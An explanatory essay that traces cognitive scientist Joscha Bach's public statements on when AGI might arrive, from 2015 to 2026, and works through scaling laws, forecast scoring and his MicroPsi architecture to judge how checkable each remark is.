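# Joscha Bach's statements on when AGI will arrive, 2015 to 2026

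## Who Joscha Bach is and what it takes to score a forecast

Joscha Bach is a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher, born in Weimar in 1973, who designs computer models of whole minds. Since at least 2015, people have asked him when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means a machine with human-like abilities across the whole range of mental tasks. People have also asked him whether bigger versions of present systems will achieve it. Someone can have a firm view on one of these questions and no view on the other. Whether Bach's answers have held up depends on which question he was answering and on what an answer must include before anyone can mark it right or wrong.

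### A designer of whole minds

Bach earned his doctorate at Osnabrück University with a thesis on what he called synthetic intelligence, then published a book, *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence PSI* (2009). The book is about a cognitive architecture, a design for a complete mind that specifies how perception, memory, motivation and reasoning fit together. Bach based his architecture, MicroPsi, on the Psi theory of Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg. Dörner had written for psychologists, and computer scientists took little notice, according to The MicroPsi Project's *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Consciousness*. Bach restated the theory more formally, added concepts for memory and attention, and turned it into software.

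Bach's *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (2016), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, describes how the architecture turns needs into motives and plans. A simulated creature that needs water has a target level and a current level, and the gap between them produces an urge. From experience, the creature has linked that urge to situations that relieved it, and the urge together with such a situation as a goal makes a motive. Several motives compete, and the creature chooses one as its intention by comparing the strength of each urge, the opportunity at hand and its chance of success. When it finds water, a pleasure signal strengthens the links back along the chain of remembered situations that led there, so the chain can serve as a plan next time.

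Bach used the same scheme for social needs, such as acceptance by a group, and for cognitive ones, such as reducing uncertainty, so curiosity works by the same mechanism as thirst. Emotion is the setting of a few general controls, including arousal and the level of detail at which the creature perceives and plans, rather than a separate module.

Near the start of the slides, Bach asks whether a mind has one organising principle or consists of many particular constraints. He favours the second view, saying that human minds solve a specific class of control problems and that general intelligence is a by-product. He then draws a mind one box at a time, starting with representations and the operations on them, then perception and action, a model of the current situation, a record of past ones, a model of the self, and so on up to motivation and emotion. He faults the classic architectures Soar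 and ACT-R for treating cognition as problem solving in isolation.

Someone who has spent years on a diagram like that will tend to compare every new system with it and look for missing parts. A program that writes fluent essays clearly has representations and operations on them. But it may have no needs and no lasting record of its own past, and a designer of minds will readily notice those gaps.

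The habit has a weakness when the question is about dates. An inventory can show that something is missing, but not how long it will take to supply. Nor can it show that anyone has to build the missing part separately, since a large enough network might develop the same function in training. Bach has taken that possibility seriously too. In early 2023 he suggested that the genome holds no detailed blueprint of the mind, only something like a seed that grows into one, as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083* records. (The transcript is a rough one that neither Bach nor the show revised, so his exact words deserve a little caution.)

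Bach later worked at the MIT Media Lab, Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, the AI Foundation and Intel Labs, then founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, as the podcaster Jim Rutt noted in *EP 334 Worldviews* in February 2026. Rutt is the institute's chairman emeritus and calls himself a colleague of Bach's, so he is a friendly interviewer.

### AGI, language models and the scaling hypothesis

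Bach told The Jim Rutt Show in that 2023 conversation that AGI "means the same thing as AI originally meant", because Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who helped to found the field in the 1950s, wanted machines with human-like abilities and beyond from the start. On this account, people needed the new term only because "AI" had come to cover narrower things. The phrase "human-level AI", used in a 2015 conversation with Bach, refers to the same goal.

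Neither phrase comes with a test. Rutt offered one in passing, whether a robot can make coffee in any kitchen in the world, and someone could actually run it. Bach's own definition of intelligence, which he gave Rutt in 2026, is harder to check: "the ability to make models, typically in the service of control". He complained that intelligence tests measure how well people apply that ability. Anyone who memorises all the items of a test gets a high score that no longer measures intelligence. By that standard, a machine's exam results are weak evidence of intelligence, and two people could watch the same system and disagree about whether a forecast of AGI had come true.

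Most of the argument about how to reach AGI now concerns large language models. Such a model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

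Most of these models since 2017 use a network design called the transformer. Its central operation, attention, gives each earlier token in the text a weight based on how relevant it looks to the current position, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In "Anna left the porter her keys because she was flying home", the network can draw heavily on "Anna" when it processes "she". Most of the design consists of many stacked layers of this operation. Bach told The Jim Rutt Show that the transformer is simple enough for a person to learn how it works in about a week. He contrasted it with an older project in which people entered knowledge by hand as logical rules and ended up with a brittle system.

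That contrast leads to the scaling hypothesis, which in Bach's wording holds that "the present approaches if you just scale them up are enough". He added that, on this view, "you might need to tweak the loss functions and so on", but nothing fundamental has to change. A loss function is the rule that turns a network's errors into a number for training to reduce. Bach was describing other people's position, and said in the same answer that he did not know whether it was true.

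The allowance for repairs determines what would count against the hypothesis. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) changed only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and left the transformer as it was. The standard optimiser needed up to 1.4 times as much computation to reach the same loss. This change of optimiser is clearly too small to count as a new route to AGI, but a motivational system like MicroPsi's, with its own way of learning, would count as one. Many possible changes fall between these two, and if one of them led to AGI, both camps could say they had been right.

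Much of the early evidence for scaling came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained transformers of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss on text that the models had not seen. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text, so lower is better. When data was plentiful and they chose the model size well for the budget, the loss followed a simple curve:

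L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the amount of computation spent on training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the software splits up the text. C₀ cancels out when one compares two training runs. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the computation.

An 11% cut is small, but it somewhat understates the gain because the loss is a logarithm. A loss of 3.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%. After the cut, the loss is 2.67 and the probability about 7%. The regularity of the gain impressed people in 2020 more than its size, as the trend held over eight orders of magnitude of computation. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of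 the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. That result is awkward for a designer of minds, but every network in the comparison was a transformer with the same job, so it doesn't test whether a different kind of part would help.

The 2020 formula now belongs to history. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero, and later versions write the flattening in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form as

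L(C) = L∞ + A · C^−α

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, A is a constant and α is the exponent. Researchers have to fit the floor and the exponent together, so the figure of 0.05 from a formula without a floor does not simply carry over. The treatise also warns that the slope differs from one experimental setting to another, and treats the law as a local description of data and not as a theorem.

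Neither version marks a point on the curve as AGI. The law relates computation to success at predicting text. The scaling hypothesis adds the claim that enough success at prediction will produce the rest of intelligence. Predicting a date would require knowing how fast computation will grow and, harder still, which value of the loss counts as AGI. So a person could accept every published scaling law and still have no timeline in the usual sense of a year, a range of years or a probability by a given date.

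### Dates, expectations and claims about method

Suppose a town is planning a bridge, and three residents comment on it in 2026. Vera says there is an 80% chance the bridge will open by the end of 2030. Tom says the opening isn't far off. Ines says it won't be a suspension bridge.

Vera has made a dated forecast, and on 1 January 2031 her neighbours can score it. A common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

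Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability she gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the bridge is open, she gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it isn't, she gets (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25. The rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a person who says 80% should be wrong one time in five, so researchers average over many forecasts. This method suits AGI poorly because AGI can arrive at most once.

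The formula can't score Tom's remark because he gave no probability and no deadline. If the bridge opens in 2034, neighbours who took him to mean five years will disagree with those who took him to mean ten about whether he was right. Bach's 2023 remark on The Jim Rutt Show that AGI was "not that far off" can't be scored for the same reason.

An undated forecast can still be partly checked by choosing a generous deadline before looking at the outcome. Most people who heard "not that far off" in 2023 would feel misled if AGI had not arrived by 2060. Comparing a speaker's statements over time is more revealing. If Tom says "not far off" every year for a decade, either his expected date gets a year later each year, or the phrase was loose enough to cover the whole decade from the start. If he moves from "not in my lifetime" to "not far off", his timeline has shortened, though nobody can say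 by how many years.

Ines has made a claim about method. The equivalent for AI would be "AGI will not be a transformer" (an invented example, not a quotation from Bach). That claim is either true or false, but no one can check it until AGI exists, and it gives no information about when that will be. If Ines had said "90%", her neighbours could work out a Brier score on opening day. Because she gave no probability, they can only call her right or wrong. Even that may be hard with AGI, since the finished system could well contain a transformer alongside other components.

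One advantage of claims about method is that people usually give reasons for them, and the reasons can be tested before the claims can. Someone who says that AGI will not be a transformer will often add that transformers cannot do some particular thing, such as learn from their own conclusions. A single transformer that does it refutes the reason, although the conclusion might still be true for other reasons. A transformer's failure to do it is weaker evidence for the reason, because next year's model may succeed.

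A designer of architectures who is asked about AGI is likely to list the parts that are missing. Such a list can be assessed the same way, item by item, by checking whether later systems acquired each function and, if so, whether engineers built the part or a larger model learned it in training.

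## 2015 to 2021: a list of missing discoveries instead of a date

The earliest firm record of what Bach thought AI was missing comes from 2015. That year Katja Grace and a colleague at AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, asked him which ingredients of human-level AI researchers still lacked and how people could make better forecasts. Grace published notes of the conversation as *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* (Grace, 2016) on 29 November 2016, with a six-point summary by Connor Flexman. Because of the delay, she first checked with Bach that the notes were not "an objectionably obsolete account of his views". Bach therefore had a chance to object, although this was a lenient standard and the summary is in Flexman's words.

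### What Bach thought was missing

According to Flexman's summary, researchers have to understand mental representations and the overall architecture of a mind before they can build human-level AI. A mental representation is an internal model that a system consults before it acts. Bach had already defended the idea in his 2013 talk *How to Build a Mind* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany. He said that a purely reactive system is very hard to build because it has to be much more complex than one with representations. For example, a reactive kitchen robot would need a rule for every view of every cupboard, while a robot with a map of the kitchen needs only the map and a way to plan routes.

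The summary also has a number in it. There are "around 12-200 regularities like backpropagation that we need to understand". Backpropagation is the method that works out how much each parameter in a neural network contributed to an error. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input x by w₁ and then multiplies the result by w₂. With x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 6. Suppose the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error. The output is too high by 1, and the algorithm passes that error backwards:

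- for w₂, the loss rises at a rate of 1 × 2 = 2 (the error times the value that reached w₂)
- for w₁, it rises at a rate of 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 (the error times w₂ times x)

Training then lowers both parameters slightly, in proportion to those rates. In a network with billions of parameters, the backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which makes training at that size practical. So a "regularity" here seems to be a general principle that fits on a page and makes a whole class of learning possible.

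Bach explained part of the reasoning behind the number in another interview that year, which the podcast TechEmergence (2015) released on 25 October. Emerj's *Trending Now* is a write-up of the interview with long quotations. He described the mind as a set of regularities that the genome specifies. Only a small part of the genome codes for the nervous system, he said, and the information would fit on a CD-ROM. Even the whole genome would almost fit, since 3 billion letters at two bits each come to 750 megabytes, slightly more than a CD-ROM holds.

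This is a reasonable argument that the blueprint for a mind can't be enormous, but we can't use it to estimate how long people will need to find that blueprint. Bach made this distinction himself. He thought that getting a mind to work would not be so complex once the principles were there, but that the reverse engineering was very difficult. Backpropagation, for example, is a short algorithm, yet almost thirty years passed between the first trainable neural networks of the late 1950s and its wide adoption after 1986.

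It is less clear how Bach got from the genome to 12 or 200. Flexman gave the basis as "known unknowns and genome complexity" but no calculation. In the TechEmergence interview, Bach guessed that deep learning had captured perhaps a dozen of the regularities. If 12 were the total, the list would already have been complete in 2015, so the range presumably covers what was still to come. Either way the estimate is loose, since 200 is nearly seventeen times 12.

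Flexman's third point is that humans "are more than reinforcement learning on computronium". Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to get more reward, and computronium is a hypothetical material that computes as efficiently as physics allows. Bach thought that most of the interesting features of mind and motivation come from our primate heritage, so a simple learning rule with vast computing power would not amount to a person.

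It might still amount to AGI, though. Bach (2015), in *The Age Of The New Machines*, traced the human desire for power and self-preservation to primate evolution rather than to intelligence, which he called a toolbox for reaching a given goal. If so, some items on his list could be necessary for a human-like mind but not for a generally intelligent one. A commenter on Grace's post raised a similar objection, pointing out that aircraft outperform birds without copying them. The commenter thought such machines could reasonably exist within 20 to 30 years, the kind of estimate Bach avoided.

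### Why no date follows from the list

To turn a number of discoveries into a date, one has to divide it by a rate:

T = N / r

where T is the time in years, N is the number of discoveries and r is how many of them researchers make per year. Bach gave no value for r. The rates below are invented, purely to show how much depends on them.

| Invented rate | 12 discoveries | 200 discoveries |
|---|---|---|
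| One a year | 12 years | 200 years |
| One a year at first, growing by 5% a year | about 9 years | about 48 years |
| Ten a year | about 1 year | 20 years |

Counting from 2015, these rates put human-level AI anywhere between 2016 and 2215.

Bach thought more funding would push the rate up. Flexman's summary describes AI funding as "now permanently colossal, which should update our predictions". In the TechEmergence interview, Bach said that AI researchers had received more money in the previous five years, particularly from private companies such as Google, than in the entire history of the field. "Permanently" is the bolder claim, because AI funding had collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Bach's reason, as reported by Faggella (2015) in *Build Strong AI that Bridges Humanity and the Powers that Be*, was that funders would stop only if they came to believe the goal was impossible,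 and fear of AI would not be enough. Anyone whose forecast allowed for another collapse should therefore have moved it earlier. The size of that change depends on how much funding speeds up discoveries of this kind, and the middle row of the table is only a guess at that.

The division also treats the discoveries as separate and equally hard, which Bach wasn't sure of. He told TechEmergence that there could well be a "silver bullet", a set of unifying principles that would make a human-like mind much easier to build. Such a discovery might remove fifty items from the list at once. Or one especially hard item could delay AGI after researchers had solved the rest.

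When the conversation turned to dates, Bach refused to give one. He said it was tempting to say 20 or 50 years, but as a software developer he knew better: "if I don't have a specification, I don't know when it will be done". Neither number is a forecast, since he mentioned both as examples of what not to say.

The comparison with software is a good one. A programmer can estimate how many weeks an online shop will take by listing its pages and comparing them with earlier jobs, but can't even list the parts of "something that thinks". An honest attempt at such a list would give roughly the 12-to-200 range. The argument's weakness is that people do forecast things without a specification, by giving wide ranges or looking at how long comparable problems took. Bach could have said "10% by 2030" and still been honest about his ignorance.

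Bach's reluctance to give a date may come partly from his doubts about expertise. According to Flexman's summary, people who work on AI learn which parts of science fiction are plausible, but constant practice can weaken their long-term perspective. Experience with real projects can also make them overestimate or underestimate the difficulty of new ones, in ways that aren't obvious. If Bach believed this, he had little reason to trust his own guess about the year AGI would arrive.

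Bach was much more confident that AGI was possible than he was about its timing. In his 2015 essay he wrote that it was "hard to guess how long" machines would take to match the generality of human intelligence, but he saw no fundamental barrier, and each part of the puzzle looked "eminently solvable" to him. He expected many kinds of narrow, task-specific AI to come first, giving people time to adapt, and did not expect general AI to appear in an instant.

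### Deep learning before and after GPT-3

In October 2015 Bach credited most of AI's recent progress to hardware. He said that some systems were getting close to human performance in vision, but that researchers had developed the ideas behind them between the 1970s and the 1990s and had lacked the computers to use them. He said that understanding of the overall architecture of the mind had advanced only a little.

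A supporter of scaling could cite these facts too. If old ideas started to work once computers were fast enough, faster computers might make them work better still. Bach instead stressed that the theory had hardly advanced. He also left open a question that both write-ups of the interview quote: "how much do we have to put into the machine in the first place?"

His next detailed comments came in 2020, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Artificial Consciousness and the Nature of Reality*. It came out on 13 June. At the end of May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Neither Bach nor Fridman mentioned the new model, so the episode is a fair sample of what Bach thought of transformers before GPT-3.

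He was particularly impressed that a transformer's attention mechanism lets it keep track of individual things through a text. He said this prevents mistakes like that of an older translation program, which translated "a bat broke the window" into German as a flying mammal breaking the window with a baseball bat. But he said a transformer's text eventually becomes incoherent, because the model doesn't yet understand that everything it writes has to refer to the same universe. AI systems lacked what he called unified learning, the ability people have to fit everything they perceive into a single model of the world.

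He also complained that backpropagation has to change a great many weights and is too slow for a human to learn Go that way in a lifetime. He thought people use attention to pick out the part of the mind that probably needs correcting, and store a memory of the change so that they can check it later. He expected a third stage of AI. Programmers first wrote the solution to a problem, then wrote a learning algorithm that finds the solution, and in the third stage would write an algorithm that finds the learning algorithm.

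Bach said that he wasn't criticising the field, since most of the people designing its methods knew about the gaps. When Fridman asked whether AGI would need a body, Bach said that a system without one would probably just need more data. If it had the time and attention to extract everything from all of YouTube, he said, "I don't think there's an obvious limit to what it can do". This was already close to an argument for scale, although extracting everything may require the learning methods that he thought were missing. He gave no arrival date in the conversation.

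Two months later Bach had seen GPT-3. In *Joscha Bach on Minds, Machines & Magic*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show from 17 August 2020, he called it an incremental extension of GPT-2 (2019) with far more data. But he noted that "the learning curves are not bending yet", so OpenAI could probably go further. He also found GPT-3's stories much more coherent. A reader could easily see where a GPT-2 story fell apart, the weakness he had described in June, whereas GPT-3 could keep its concepts consistent for at least the length of a story.

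Bach kept his larger criticism, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no model of a single connected universe with themselves in it, but he now attributed this to what OpenAI had trained them to do rather than to a limit in their design. He made a similar point about goals. He said that people predict the future partly from what they want to happen, and that transformers at the time did not, though nothing inherent in their construction prevented it.

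Bach also addressed the objection that a program trained only on text can't understand anything because it has no contact with the world. He suggested imagining a mind with no access to reality except its imagination and an enormous number of books. It could search for a universe in which all those symbols make sense together. If only a few arrangements fit, it might find the right one and then read the physics papers. Bach said he didn't know whether anyone could prove this impossible. Rutt was doubtful and proposed a tougher test than fluent writing, which was to read all of cognitive science and work out which new theories or experiments the field needs. Rutt did not think a future GPT-4 would manage that.

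Bach thought deep learning was powerful but incomplete, both before and after GPT-3, so "sceptic of deep learning" is a poor label for him in these years. GPT-3 seems to have changed how soon he expected to see a limit. He told Rutt that transformers were a very simple idea that OpenAI had scaled up, with "not an obvious limit that we have hit yet". He found this "in some sense, terrifying", because researchers would inevitably discover improvements in the next few years. These remarks differ much more from those of 2015, when he stressed how little the theory had advanced, than from those of June. Rutt and Bach discussed GPT-3 again that October, in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP87 Joscha Bach on Theories of Consciousness* (2020), but as part of a conversation about consciousness.

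### "Maybe even in the next two years"

The August conversation also contains the closest thing to a forecast in these interviews. Rutt asked whether Bach was still optimistic about machines at human level and beyond, and Bach answered, "Of course". He said he didn't know how long it would take, or whether it would happen in our lifetime. But he saw a "significant probability" of something that was not human-like, yet superhuman in many areas and good enough in others. He said it might come "in our lifetime, or maybe even in the next two years".

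Bach was describing an uneven system, strong in some areas and passable in others, so August 2022, two years after the remark, should not be listed as his date for AGI. "Significant probability" could mean 10% or 60%, and "maybe" makes the deadline even less firm. The transcript is also as rough as the one from 2023, and if the transcriber misheard "few" as "two", Bach gave no specific deadline. The remark does show that in 2020 he considered very short timelines possible.

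His guesses about hardware also suggest that AGI was waiting on ideas rather than computing power. Bach thought there was a chance that about $20,000 worth of computing equipment, small enough to fit in a basement, could replicate what a human brain does. He reasoned that the brain's basic unit might be the minicolumn, a small group of neurons in the cortex, rather than the single neuron. That gives around 100 million units, which might fit on a few large graphics processors. He admitted that he was "squinting a lot", and Rutt's estimate was a million dollars, but any large company could already afford either amount.

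By 2021 Bach had a partial answer to how much people would have to build into a machine. In *Nature of Reality, Dreams, and Consciousness*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he sketched a conscious machine with three parts: a perceptual system that predicts the next sensory input, a motivational system that determines what matters, and an attention system that selects what to examine and records what it has tried. The design resembles MicroPsi, which he had built earlier. But when Fridman suggested that a football-playing robot would get its agency from its programmer, Bach replied that one would probably train the whole system end to end, from raw sensation to action. "You maybe need to give it a few priors", he added, meaning built-in assumptions that help it learn.

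He was talking about one robot, so the answer may not apply to AGI in general. If it does, training could find some of the missing regularities on the 2015 list without anyone understanding them first, and the date would depend less on the pace of human discovery. Bach still thought that no existing AI could build a unified model of the world. He saw no reason why robots shouldn't get there "at some point in the not too distant future", but he gave no year.

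## 2022 to 2026: open to scaling, still without a date

In 2022 Bach helped organise an invitation-only workshop in Monterey, California, that brought together supporters of the scaling hypothesis and people who thought larger models were missing something. Early the next year he told The Jim Rutt Show that he had deliberately invited scaling supporters from in and around OpenAI. The other side brought long lists of what AI lacked and of older approaches it would need to add. The scaling supporters answered that none of it was necessary, because the problems would disappear with more training. In Bach's view, "there was no counter-argument that stuck".

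Bach is the only source for this account, and he named none of the participants. The scaling advocates also had the easier side of the argument, because "train it more" is very hard to refute in a meeting when the test is a model nobody has trained yet. The critics' failure shows only that they had no proof of a limit, not that scaling will work. Bach drew about the same conclusion and said he didn't know whether the scaling hypothesis was true.

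In 2015, Bach had said that 12 to 200 principles were still missing. He didn't withdraw that claim in 2023, but he had lost patience with people who only recited lists of what AI lacked. He complained that many critics of AI were like language models that had stopped training in 2003, completely predictable and unresponsive to counter-arguments.

### An engineering answer to each objection

The conversation with Rutt dates from about February 2023, just after Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine and about a month before GPT-4 was released. Bach called the AI methods of the time "brutalist" and very unlike a mind. He said a learning algorithm can correlate 800 million pictures until the structure of the world emerges, which no person could do sitting in a dark room.

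His complaint was about waste. He said that a neuron fires on average only about once every six seconds, or 0.16 times a second. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, which gives

16 billion × 0.16 ≈ 2.6 billion firings per second

This is presumably the source of Bach's naive estimate that imitating the cortex would take 2.5 gigaflops (billions of arithmetic operations per second), far less than an ordinary phone can do. He immediately rejected the estimate, because a neuron that isn't firing is still taking in signals and learning. But he thought such sparse activity suggested that learning could be much more efficient. He was also struck that the image generator Stable Diffusion fits celebrities, dinosaurs, cars and classical art into two gigabytes, and guessed that a human mind stores about as much.

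Bach then proposed a fix for each of the usual objections to language models. One objection is that a trained model doesn't keep learning from experience. He suggested saving new facts in a database that the model consults before it answers. When the database gets too big, the operators would stop the system overnight, train the network on the contents, empty the database and start again. He thought people may work in a similar way, since they rarely accept a fundamentally new idea before they have slept on it. For a model that is bad at algebra, he suggested teaching it to use an algebra program.

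These are sketches, and the overnight one leaves out a well-known difficulty. A network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, so the engineers would have to mix in old material or protect old parameters. Still, a sketch is enough to answer someone who says it can't be done at all.

He treated two gaps as more serious. Systems had to be able to learn from their own thoughts, as people do when a conclusion changes how they think, and to test reality with experiments. He thought that with those abilities they could "grow as intelligent minds", but he gave no date.

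At the end Rutt asked Bach to say when AGI would arrive, or to say that he couldn't. He answered that he didn't know. In the rough transcript he then says that his timelines "haven't changed very much" and that his feeling of AGI being "not that far off" is also the same as before. He joins these statements with "but", although they don't contrast, so the transcriber may have misheard or dropped a word. If Bach said that his timelines *had* changed, the sentence would make better sense and mean nearly the opposite. The transcript's wording is therefore poor evidence on whether his expectations moved. The rest of the answer shows more clearly that AGI felt fairly close to him and that he didn't know whether present approaches or new ones would lead to it.

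### Brute force in the summer of 2023

In the summer of 2023, after GPT-4 came out in March, Bach was still calling language models brutalist and ugly on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Joscha Bach*). He compared them to chess programs. Claude Shannon had described two ways for a machine to play chess. It could follow a long, careful plan, as people do, or search through as many possible moves as time allows. Programs that relied on search became better than people. Bach thought language models were applying the search strategy to thought.

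The comparison somewhat weakens his complaint, since the ugly method won at chess. He seemed aware of this, saying "My issue is I don't like them" and calling them the only thing that worked at the time. But chess, unlike thought in general, has rules that settle who has won.

He expected something else to come along, and suspected that the AGI that was "going to be more interesting" would use slightly different algorithms from the current transformers, "or sometimes massively different" ones. That doesn't rule out a less interesting AGI made of transformers, and a slight difference could be one of the adjustments that the scaling hypothesis already allows. A few minutes later he said there was no reason to believe that language models would necessarily hit a problem that kept them from general intelligence, though he didn't know that they wouldn't. Late in the conversation he added that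 it wasn't clear to him whether language models could force their way to AGI.

Bach also replied to François Chollet, an AI researcher who argues that these models only interpolate between things people have already written. Bach's remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous a model is. The network gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

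pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 2. At T = 1 the model picks the higher-scoring one about 7.4 times as often as the other, and at T = 2 only about 2.7 times as often. A higher temperature therefore produces more unusual output, most of it nonsense. Bach imagined output that was 90% nonsense and 10% viable, with a prover to filter out the nonsense. He thought creative people do much the same in their heads.

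With a perfect filter and independent attempts, 22 tries would give a 90% chance of at least one viable idea, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. The filter is the hard part. If it wrongly passes 5% of the bad ideas, 100 attempts would leave 10 good ideas and 4 or 5 bad ones, so almost a third of the ideas it passes would be bad. The scheme should work well for mathematical proofs, which a program can check, and much less well for philosophy or business plans.

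Bach expected engineers to soon build cognitive architectures in which every module was a language model or something like one. He took the idea further that same summer in *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, an interview with The Inside View. He said someone might connect a hundred copies of an existing model, each acting like a brain area, and "maybe that's sufficient to get to AGI", then added, "Who knows?" In that case, designers of cognitive architectures and supporters of scaling could both have been right. But Bach was arguing that a pause in AI research would not work, and that argument requires only that AGI from existing models be possible.

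### A chart and a refusal

Two passages in The Inside View look like evidence about dates. The host, Michaël Trazzi, had drawn a joke chart of well-known people in AI, with one axis for whether AGI would be good and another for whether it would come soon, meaning in the next five or ten years. Bach disagreed with where Trazzi had put him and said he belonged between Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, and Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI.

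That might suggest that Bach expected AGI by about 2033, but only weakly, because Trazzi had made the chart in a few hours and explained what "soon" meant only after Bach had chosen his spot. Trazzi then asked whether Bach mostly expected a good outcome, and Bach said it was likely. They didn't return to the timing axis. Bach's earlier reply to the chart on Twitter, that he was a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good", was also about outcomes. By "doomer" he meant that people would one day share the planet with smarter, more conscious beings, whose decisions he expected to be better than ours.

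The other passage is easy to quote out of context. Trazzi asked for the chance that half of humanity would die within 50 years from causes other than AI, and Bach replied, "I cannot put any numbers on this". He explained that too many factors interact and that forecasts 50 years ahead are usually terrible. He might well say the same about AGI, but he didn't say it in this exchange.

Bach also made firmer statements on The Inside View. Asked about the risks of AGI, he called it "pretty much certain" that AI would happen. He thought research was still too slow but hadn't reached a plateau. Most of his remarks don't specify a task and a standard, but he did so for self-driving cars, which he suspected would have to be AGI "in some sense", or at least smarter than horses, to become 99.99% reliable.

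### The master algorithm

Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, asked Bach about timelines more directly than anyone before him. They talked in 2024, after meeting in Frankfurt that summer, but the episode came out on 2 January 2025.

Hsu first asked what Bach had expected when he was young. Bach said AGI had seemed obviously on its way, and he would have been "really, really surprised" if it had not happened in his lifetime. He thought computers could do anything and were getting faster. A machine that thought ten times more slowly than he did would have been fine, as long as someone figured out how thinking worked.

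Bach was born in 1973, so a lifetime of 80 years would put that deadline at 2053. But he was about fifty when he recalled this boyhood belief, and people easily revise such memories. In August 2020 he had told Rutt that he didn't know whether human-level machines would come in our lifetime. He also admitted to Hsu that as a child he had been too optimistic about technology, expecting medical advances and trips to Mars that never came.

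Hsu then asked how much of Bach's remaining life would pass before AGI, and how he felt about the next decade. Bach replied, "I always felt that I don't really have a timeline." He found it hard to estimate how many years something would take when people don't know how to do it, which is much the same reason he gave in 2015.

Bach's statement to Hsu that he has never had a timeline seems to conflict with his telling Rutt in 2023 that his timelines hadn't changed. He probably used the word loosely with Rutt, to mean a general sense of how near AGI was, and strictly with Hsu, to mean a specific year. If so, the two answers are consistent, but they contain very little that could have changed measurably.

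Bach understood why others had become more willing to give dates. He told Hsu that the scaling hypothesis seems to make progress predictable, because more data and computation bring steady gains. He said researchers had spent most of the field's history looking instead for a master algorithm that, once written, would improve itself, learn how to learn, and go on to learn everything. Such an algorithm would not produce a slow, regular trend to extrapolate, so if AGI depends on one, its arrival date depends on when someone discovers it.

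Bach still suspected that a master algorithm existed. He argued that reading more gives people more to think with but doesn't make them much better at thinking, and that some people have more raw mental power than others and need far less data than a language model does. He also pointed out that nobody discovered the transformer by having a transformer in their head. In his plainest claim about method in these years, he said he expected AGI to be "a different algorithm than a transformer".

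Bach's argument from human inventors is weaker than it sounds, because the people who designed the transformer had learned to do research, and a transformer might learn to do so too, whatever its underlying algorithm. Bach raised this objection himself when he described the universality hypothesis, which he had first met in the work of Chris Olah, who studied vision networks at OpenAI. Olah's group found that networks with different designs learn many of the same features. Bach combined this with work by Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT on similarities between such networks and the visual cortex, and suggested that any sufficiently general learner with enough data and computation may end up with an equivalent internal structure. He suggested that if you train a system for long enough on everything you perceive and do, "you will wake up in it".

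He immediately asked whether that was really the case. There is good reason to doubt it, because two programs can sort every list into the same order by different steps, one by swapping neighbouring items and the other by splitting the list and merging the halves. A defender could answer that a network of limited size can't memorise a whole life and has to find compact rules, and that there may not be many that work. Only experiments can settle how far this holds. If it does, a transformer could learn to be intelligent without being the master algorithm, and Bach granted that one could call it a meta-learning algorithm, one that learns how to learn. He said there was no proof that transformers were insufficient or that the scaling hypothesis was wrong.

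Bach was working with Liquid AI, a company that develops alternatives to the transformer, and Manifold's *Joscha Bach* spends about twelve minutes on the company, according to its chapter list. His work there gave him a professional reason to expect transformers to be replaced. But he had told Fridman much the same in 2023 and had criticised in 2020 the way deep learning learns, so the job probably followed from the opinion. When Hsu mentioned rumours that scaling was slowing down, Bach replied that people had always expected a plateau and that progress had continued, rather than using the rumours to support his case.

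### 2025 and 2026

By autumn 2025 Bach had moved a little further from the sceptics. In The Recursive's *TEDAI Vienna*, an interview from a conference that year, he said that people who had predicted an imminent limit had been wrong because new ideas kept emerging. The latest was to build reasoning into models, so that they read a text, reflect on it and learn from their reflections. He had told Rutt in 2023 that models lacked the crucial ability to learn from their own thoughts. In the 2025 interview he called it an open question whether models could become as coherent as a critical human reader, but said there was no proof that they couldn't.

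He gave no date for AGI there either, but he said that economies would probably take longer to absorb AI than many labs imagined, as they had with the internet. This prediction is about adoption, so someone who expects AGI very soon could agree with it.

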